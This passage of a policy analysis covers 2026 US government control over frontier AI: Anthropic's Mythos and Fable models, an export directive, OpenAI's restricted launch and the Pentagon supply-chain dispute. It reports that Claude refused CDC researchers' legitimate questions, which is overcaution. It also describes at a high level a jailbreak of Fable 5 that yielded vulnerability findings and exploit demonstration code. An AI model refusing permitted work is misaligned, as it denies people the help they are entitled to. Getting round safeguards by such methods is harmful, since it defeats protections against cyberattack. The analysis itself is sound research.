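Labs can limit what customers do with a model already on sale through classifiers and account bans, and they can also keep a new model from most customers. Anthropic did the latter on its own initiative in April 2026. By the end of June, a US government order had led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, and a government request had led OpenAI to launch its own with only about 20 customers.

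### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access.

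The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Attackers could use the same ability, and Anthropic expected other developers' models to match it before long. Glasswing therefore gave defenders the kind of head start Commey modeled.

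By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), and were finding them faster than people could verify, disclose and patch them. On 26 June OpenAI claimed that its new GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting flaws. If OpenAI was right, defenders had less than three months before a second lab announced a comparable model, though OpenAI also restricted access to its model.

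### Scarcity as marketing

Some observers thought Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to create publicity, and the announcement resembled a product launch. Anthropic named famous partners, gave test scores showing that the model led in coding, and set the price for later use at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI later charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, which would average $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organizations. A partner that organized its security work around the model while usage was free might later become a paying customer.

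David Sacks complained that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", but conceded that there was "some truth to it" (Associated Press report in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Mythos's abilities do seem to have been real, since Anthropic reported the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws to the programmers responsible, who fixed them. Even if the warning was accurate, it could also have served as advertising for Anthropic.

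Anthropic's later behavior supports the security explanation somewhat better than the claim that it wanted scarcity for its own sake. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, and it says it doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. But a marketing motive is still possible, because a company could also use nine weeks of scarcity to build demand for a public version.

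In October Anthropic replaced the single list of Glasswing partners with three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify. Restricted access, which began as an exception for one model, became a regular way for Anthropic to sell its models' strongest cyber abilities.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

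1. The director of the NSA sets a classified threshold for cyber ability. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and they receive the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

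The order counts the 30 days from the planned release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. It doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify.

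The length of the waiting period affected labs' revenue as well as security. A rejected draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. A 90-day wait would take up half of the first six months in which a model might be sold, a 30-day wait a sixth, and a 14-day wait about a thirteenth. The actual loss of revenue would be smaller, because customers would continue to use older models and the lab could do its own testing during the wait. If every lab waited equally long, none would lose ground to the others, much as under the common rule in Gan's race model, but a voluntary process can't guarantee that they all will.

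The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies other weaknesses in the voluntary approach. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the dangers. Companies that participate may work more closely with security agencies, but they may also face questions about their models' design and training data, and these details become a target for spies once the government holds them.

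In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" but expects it to have mandatory implications. The European Union takes a more open approach. Its AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models, but RUSI points out that it does so under published legal powers.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received the Commerce Department's directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals.

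The department used export controls instead of the voluntary process, which was still seven weeks from its deadline. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". This is how the directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

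Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, but left older ones such as Opus 4.8 available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If officials made those requests before 12 June, they turned to compulsion after persuasion failed, and a lab that receives a similar request in future will know that refusing may lead to compulsion.

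### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and a financial backer, so it would be hard to dismiss the report as an attack by a hostile competitor.

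Anthropic accepted that the method worked but denied that it gave users anything dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. A foreigner cut off from Fable 5 could therefore get the same help from other models.

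Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, but outside experts also doubted the government's case. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the abilities Amazon had demonstrated were not cutting-edge.

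Officials also worried about future jailbreaks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so someone who removed enough of Fable's safeguards could gain abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behavior, from a universal one, which unlocks many. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic admitted that somebody probably would eventually.

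The dispute was therefore largely about whether a narrow jailbreak is good evidence that a universal one will soon follow. Anthropic believed that no developer could avoid narrow jailbreaks and argued that recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases. It relied on monitoring to catch attacks that got past the first safeguards, and kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to support this monitoring, despite the harm to its relations with customers.

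Anthropic later proposed judging jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how far the user's abilities exceed what existing tools provide
- how many kinds of attack the method works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the method into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The same report could alarm an official who noticed how easy the bypass was and reassure an engineer who looked at what the bypass produced.

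The government's directive was poorly matched to the danger of a jailbreak, which is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. It covered only foreigners, including those Anthropic employed to improve the model. Restricting only foreigners would make more sense if the main aim was to deny the technology to rival states. But officials may have chosen export controls because they could use them immediately, so the choice is weak evidence of their aim.

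### How access returned

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. This choice makes sense if the government trusted the selected users more than it trusted the safeguards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, telling Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a license to export either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and sends them to Opus 4.8. Since Amazon's method produced only what Anthropic called routine defensive work,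 the change may have made Fable 5 less useful to defenders without hindering attackers much.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff for joint research, a significant amount of computing power, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The company also had a commercial reason to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off. The promises therefore aren't evidence that Anthropic had come to accept the government's view of the danger.

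On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Lutnick described what happened instead as working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

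### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day the government partly relented on Mythos 5. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, would limit initial access to a small group of partners. AsiaOne reported that there were about 20.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI said only that it had told officials which partners were taking part, while AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration had to approve the partners. Sam Altman's reaction fits the second account better. He supported extensive safety testing but wrote, as TechCentral reports, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

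OpenAI's own tests gave little reason for such a narrow launch. GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without human help, so it stayed below the level that OpenAI calls critical. But one reason OpenAI gave for a phased release was that tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default. It complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a lab that didn't cooperate. Its compliance is weak evidence that it found the security case convincing.

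Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then showed the framework to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor's coverage, reports that smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly left out.

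In September, more than 25 organizations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued in a letter that secrecy strengthens the largest labs while everyone else has to guess at the rules. CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still not public, and that had not changed by mid-October.

There is a good reason to keep the exact tests secret. Developers who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tests might also reveal which attacks the NSA fears most. But this doesn't justify hiding who must be consulted, how long a review can last or how a company can challenge a decision. The Chinese government published numerical thresholds in its draft export controls and invited comments on them.

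*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a model and is penalized for releasing one without it. Executive Order 14409 requires no permission, and one clause bars reading its frontier-model provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Formally, the company decides whether to take part and when to release its model.

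The directive of 12 June is better evidence for Conner's charge than the order is, because for 18 days Anthropic needed an export license to provide its models to foreigners. The government can use that power again whether or not a lab joins the voluntary process. The charge would be weaker if a lab refused a preview, released a highly capable model and suffered no consequences. The June cases suggest instead that a lab takes a commercial risk if it treats the process as voluntary.

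Conner also asks whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the US government restricted this access, labs would lose an evaluator that is better funded than its American counterpart.

### The September accord and the testing center

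On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It covers the companies' internal controls but does not determine who may use a new model. At first it had no deadlines. According to a White House statement that CNA (2026) summarizes, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December and agreed on the following dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
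|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing other systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

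The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor does a good job. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to displease the company.

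A government laboratory could provide a more independent check, but the American one has become less visible. The Commerce Department tests new models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. It has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

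Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders can't compare unpublished findings with what companies claim.

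In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts considered the safeguards strong even though the Commerce Department had treated them as inadequate. A published test report could have confirmed Anthropic's account or shown what it left out.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organization, argues that the administration is presenting model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this pushes aside concerns about privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his new AI task force gives this view some support, as does the role he gave Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

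### What the restrictions cost

Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of Fable 5 when a new model is most valuable, but the company has not published how much revenue it lost. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, or about $1.6 billion over 18 days, which is a rough ceiling on the loss. The actual loss was probably a small part of this, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use every older Claude model. Some may also have bought later what they could not buy in June.

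The damage to foreign trust could last longer but is harder to measure. When the restrictions ended, American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for its partners abroad.

RUSI connects the shutdown with a wider push for independence from American AI. The European Commission has announced measures to develop European technology, and a British group that includes the defense companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But Europeans wanted such independence before June, and these plans don't show that American companies have lost sales. RUSI doubts that full independence is achievable.

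Countries that can't build their own models already have cheaper alternatives to American ones. Singapore's national AI program uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. American labs therefore have competitors for foreign customers, but these examples don't show that the June directive drove any customer away. Evidence of that would be canceled contracts or a fall in foreign revenue after June that competitors' new models and prices couldn't explain.

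### Who may benefit

Trusted partners benefit from having a strong model before other companies do. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies among the first Glasswing partners, could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws while most of their competitors could not. The flaws the partners found are good evidence that access was useful, but no public data shows that it won them customers.

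Labs may also gain from trusted status, as RUSI suggests. Cooperating with the government may be necessary for good treatment, but Anthropic's experience suggests it may not be enough. Anthropic had worked with the government on the approach behind the executive order and on testing Fable 5 before launch, yet it received the directive three days after the launch. The Pentagon had also designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

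Large labs may benefit from government review because it burdens smaller labs more. Anthropic can assign staff to work beside government evaluators, give the government computing power and watch for jailbreaks around the clock. If officials came to expect this from every developer, the cost would take up a much larger share of a small developer's budget. Large companies also learned the contents of the framework first, which lets them plan their launches around it. Semafor's report is evidence of this unequal access, but no smaller developer is known to have had to delay or cancel a model because of the framework.

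Open-weight developers can't withdraw a model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so the government has more reason to intervene beforehand. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether officials would expect a preview or how long they might ask it to wait.

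## Government customers and what labs build for them

The US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, though its agencies had been using them since 2024. To win government customers, labs have changed their usage rules, adapted their models and gone through long security checks. These contracts bring in little money compared with sales to businesses, but a government can pressure a lab in ways an ordinary customer can't.

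### Four markets for AI

CNAS expects labs to build what their most lucrative customers want. It divides those customers into four markets and asks how much each would lose if an AI system failed or someone misused it.

| Market | How the lab earns money | Why the customer may want safety | Where the incentive fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Subscriptions and tailored products at high prices | Regulators, lawsuits and damage to its reputation | Buyers struggle to tell which model is safer |
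| Consumer | Advertising, small subscriptions, shopping links, sale of data | Worry about personal data | Users bear little of the harm to society |
| Government | Procurement contracts | Mistakes can kill, and the state bears much of the cost of a catastrophe | The state may want safeguards removed |
| Internal use | Better future models, or profits from advertising, trading or drug design | Few people have access, which limits misuse | Outsiders can't inspect the model |

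CNAS is most hopeful about enterprises, which industry insiders expect to become the largest market. A power company that could face lawsuits over a faulty system has reason to pay for a reliable one, and labs might then compete to offer it. But only 18 percent of American businesses reported using AI in the Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, and a business that wants a safe model may not recognize one. Labs write their safety documents mainly for other developers, and each lab uses a different format. Some large insurers now exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't price the risk.

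### What cautious buyers are cautious about

CNAS also expects governments to be even more cautious than businesses, and governments do check suppliers carefully. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

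A customer can be careful about its own risks without wanting a lab to prevent misuse. Most buyers want a model that works and keeps their data private. Meeting those demands reduces accidents and leaks, which also helps the public. Limits on misuse protect other people from the customer, who gains little from the limits and may find them a nuisance.

Anthropic retained Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days as a safeguard, which gave customers who cared about confidentiality a reason to avoid the product. According to thezvi, the retention was one of the problems that held back the company's growth in the third quarter of 2026.

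Governments have similarly mixed interests. CNAS warns that governments may press labs to relax safeguards for military and police work, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. There, the government was cautious about whether the model would work when soldiers needed it but opposed limits on how they could use it.

### How the labs moved into defense

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said that it was already working with a Pentagon research agency on cybersecurity tools, and that the old wording made it unclear whether such work was allowed.

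Anthropic says it has supported the military on classified networks since June 2024. That November it announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data analysis company with many defense and intelligence customers, to supply Claude to US government agencies. The same week, Meta opened its Llama models to the US military. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems that detect and respond to attacking drones.

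Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested its work on software that analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

All four companies loosened their rules or took on defense work within about 13 months. They said they did this largely to supply their own government, but each also gained access to a new market. A company that follows its competitors into defense work risks less criticism than the first to enter, so Google's change is weaker evidence that it believed its stated reason than the same change would have been in 2023.

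By July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The contracts were meant to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI.

### Models for government use

The Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Training shapes how the model responds, separate safeguards can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and customers agree to a usage policy.

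Claude Gov has weaker safeguards in the middle layer. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The department's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

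According to the California court's order, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those prohibitions and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it had only the contract to rely on. A lab that supplies a classified network therefore gives up much of the monitoring it can do when customers use a closed model through an ordinary API.

In January 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged wider access. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. At those prices the labs must have wanted something other than immediate revenue, such as later contracts or officials who were used to their products.

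Labs also offer cyber tools to vetted defenders. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing two months later. Many of the customers for these tools are private companies, so a lab can serve a national security aim without selling to the government.

### What the contracts are worth

The $200 million was a ceiling, and OpenAI's contract, announced in June 2025, committed the Pentagon to only about $2 million at signing. The table overstates the contracts' importance because it compares the full ceiling with one year's revenue. Anthropic's agreement covered two years, so spreading the ceiling over both would halve the agreement's share of annual revenue.

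| Company | Annualized revenue in mid-2025 | $200 million as a share | Later annualized revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $4 billion | 5% | about $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | 2% | about $24 billion (March 2026) | 0.8% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | about $386 billion | 0.05% | about $403 billion (all of 2025) | 0.05% |

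Anthropic's later figure is its third-quarter revenue, as reported by Financial Express, multiplied by four. At that pace, the company takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. The contract mattered more to xAI, which reportedly expected revenue of about $500 million in 2025. The comparison leaves out sales through contractors such as Palantir, so the government's total spending on these models is higher by an unknown amount.

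Since direct sales to the government are so small, its influence on labs probably comes more from its other powers. A lab can't work on classified systems without a clearance, and the June export directive showed that the government can interrupt a lab's commercial sales too. Procurement rules also affect far more than the government's own purchases, because they can bind contractors and subcontractors that buy AI for many purposes. The government's decision to clear or ban a supplier may also influence customers such as banks and hospitals, which can't easily judge a model's security themselves.

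CNAS recommends that governments reward safe and secure AI through their purchasing. In January 2026, the Department of War used its buying power to remove suppliers' restrictions.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

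Anthropic objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because it believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that the consequences of a mistake were too grave. That objection could disappear as models improve. The company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that using current models in such weapons would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians.

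Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that existing law did not anticipate AI. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, for example, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles that human analysts would never have time to compile. A contract that allowed every lawful use might therefore allow much of the surveillance Anthropic opposed.

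The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, an American radio station. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on these uses would have had little practical effect on the department. It objected mainly to giving a supplier the final say.

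Who has the final say matters most in borderline cases. Officials and a supplier could disagree about how much human involvement makes a weapon non-autonomous, or how many people's records an agency can search before the search becomes mass surveillance. Under its terms, Anthropic could claim that an operation broke the contract even if the government's lawyers had approved it.

Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable but said the department had other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it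 considers essential. Together, the threats treated Claude as both too risky to use and too important to do without. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The designation and the competitors' contracts

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told defense contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied this designation to an American company.

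The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, so most customers could carry on as before. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the department switched. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

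OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work on the night of the deadline. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added more explicit wording on surveillance, and Sam Altman admitted he had rushed the announcement.

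OpenAI's limit on weapons depended on existing law and policy, which the government can change, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's limit is therefore weakest when a dangerous use is legal, which is the situation that most worried Anthropic. OpenAI could still argue that it had secured much of the same protection and kept its influence with the government.

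Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider.

Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the military more than what the military could get. A lone refusal, like a lone pause in development, has a limited effect because competitors can continue. Anthropic's refusal might still have strengthened the position of people at other labs who wanted limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity.

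### Why two courts disagreed

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could reach Claude through a backdoor after the department installed the model.

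The government later abandoned that idea and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It was left arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company right after the designation and was now discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

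On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was involved.

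The majority did not require any sign of hostile intent, because soldiers could die if a model refuses to cooperate during an operation, whether or not its developer meant any harm. In California, by contrast, Lin had held that the other law required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, thought the 2018 act also required a bad motive.

The courts also appear to have weighed the same evidence differently. The appeals panel cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. This seems to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which Lin's order discusses. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence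 of how Claude Gov would behave in combat. The panel also cited Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms, which is more relevant to the department's concern.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the panel also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory push updates to it. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer trains its models and most update them.

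Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until Anthropic wins, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work despite the California ruling.

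### What the refusal cost

Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even the low end of that range exceeds the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Most of the financial risk in refusing therefore came from other customers. Cautious businesses could drop Claude to avoid legal trouble with the government, even if they had no doubts about the model.

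Anthropic has continued to grow so far. Its revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Harris and Cho report that contractors became more cautious about Claude, but that public use of it surged. The publicity may have offset some of the losses. This evidence doesn't show how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. A small company that depended on defense contractors might not survive similar treatment.

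The department has not softened its position. The day after the share sale, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two restrictions the California court described. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

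### Whether a supplier should set limits

The best argument for the department is that it can't safely depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful order. Unlike a company's executives, elected officials answer to voters for how they use force. A commander who has planned an operation around a model may have no time to replace it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Canceling Anthropic's own contract would not fully solve this problem, because other contractors could still build Claude into the systems they sell to the military.

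Anthropic's best argument is that the department may buy AI from someone else but should not penalize the company for stating its limits openly. Amodei offered several times to help the department switch. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar case to the D.C. Circuit in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation. Such a penalty could also make the military less safe, because a developer often knows best where its model fails and has less reason to speak up if its customer may treat the warning as disloyalty.

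The department's argument justifies controlling which models contractors put into military systems, but not Hegseth's original order to end all business with Anthropic, because a contractor that uses Claude for payroll poses no danger to soldiers. Hegseth also weakened the department's case by announcing the designation four days before he made the formal determination. The former officials called this a sign that he had reached the conclusion first and found the reasons later. The department could fairly reply that it needed to keep using Claude while it found a replacement, but that doesn't explain why it announced the result before finishing the review.

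## The security argument in lobbying and chip exports

AI companies want things from the US government besides contracts, such as relief from state laws, permission to train on copyrighted text, and rules on who may buy advanced chips. They cite national security to justify these requests, even when their requests conflict.

In February 2025 the White House invited public comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, the White House asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and how to avoid burdening companies unnecessarily. This wording gave any company that wanted a favor reason to present it as a way to beat China, so the language of the submissions is weak evidence of the companies' motives.

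### What five companies asked for

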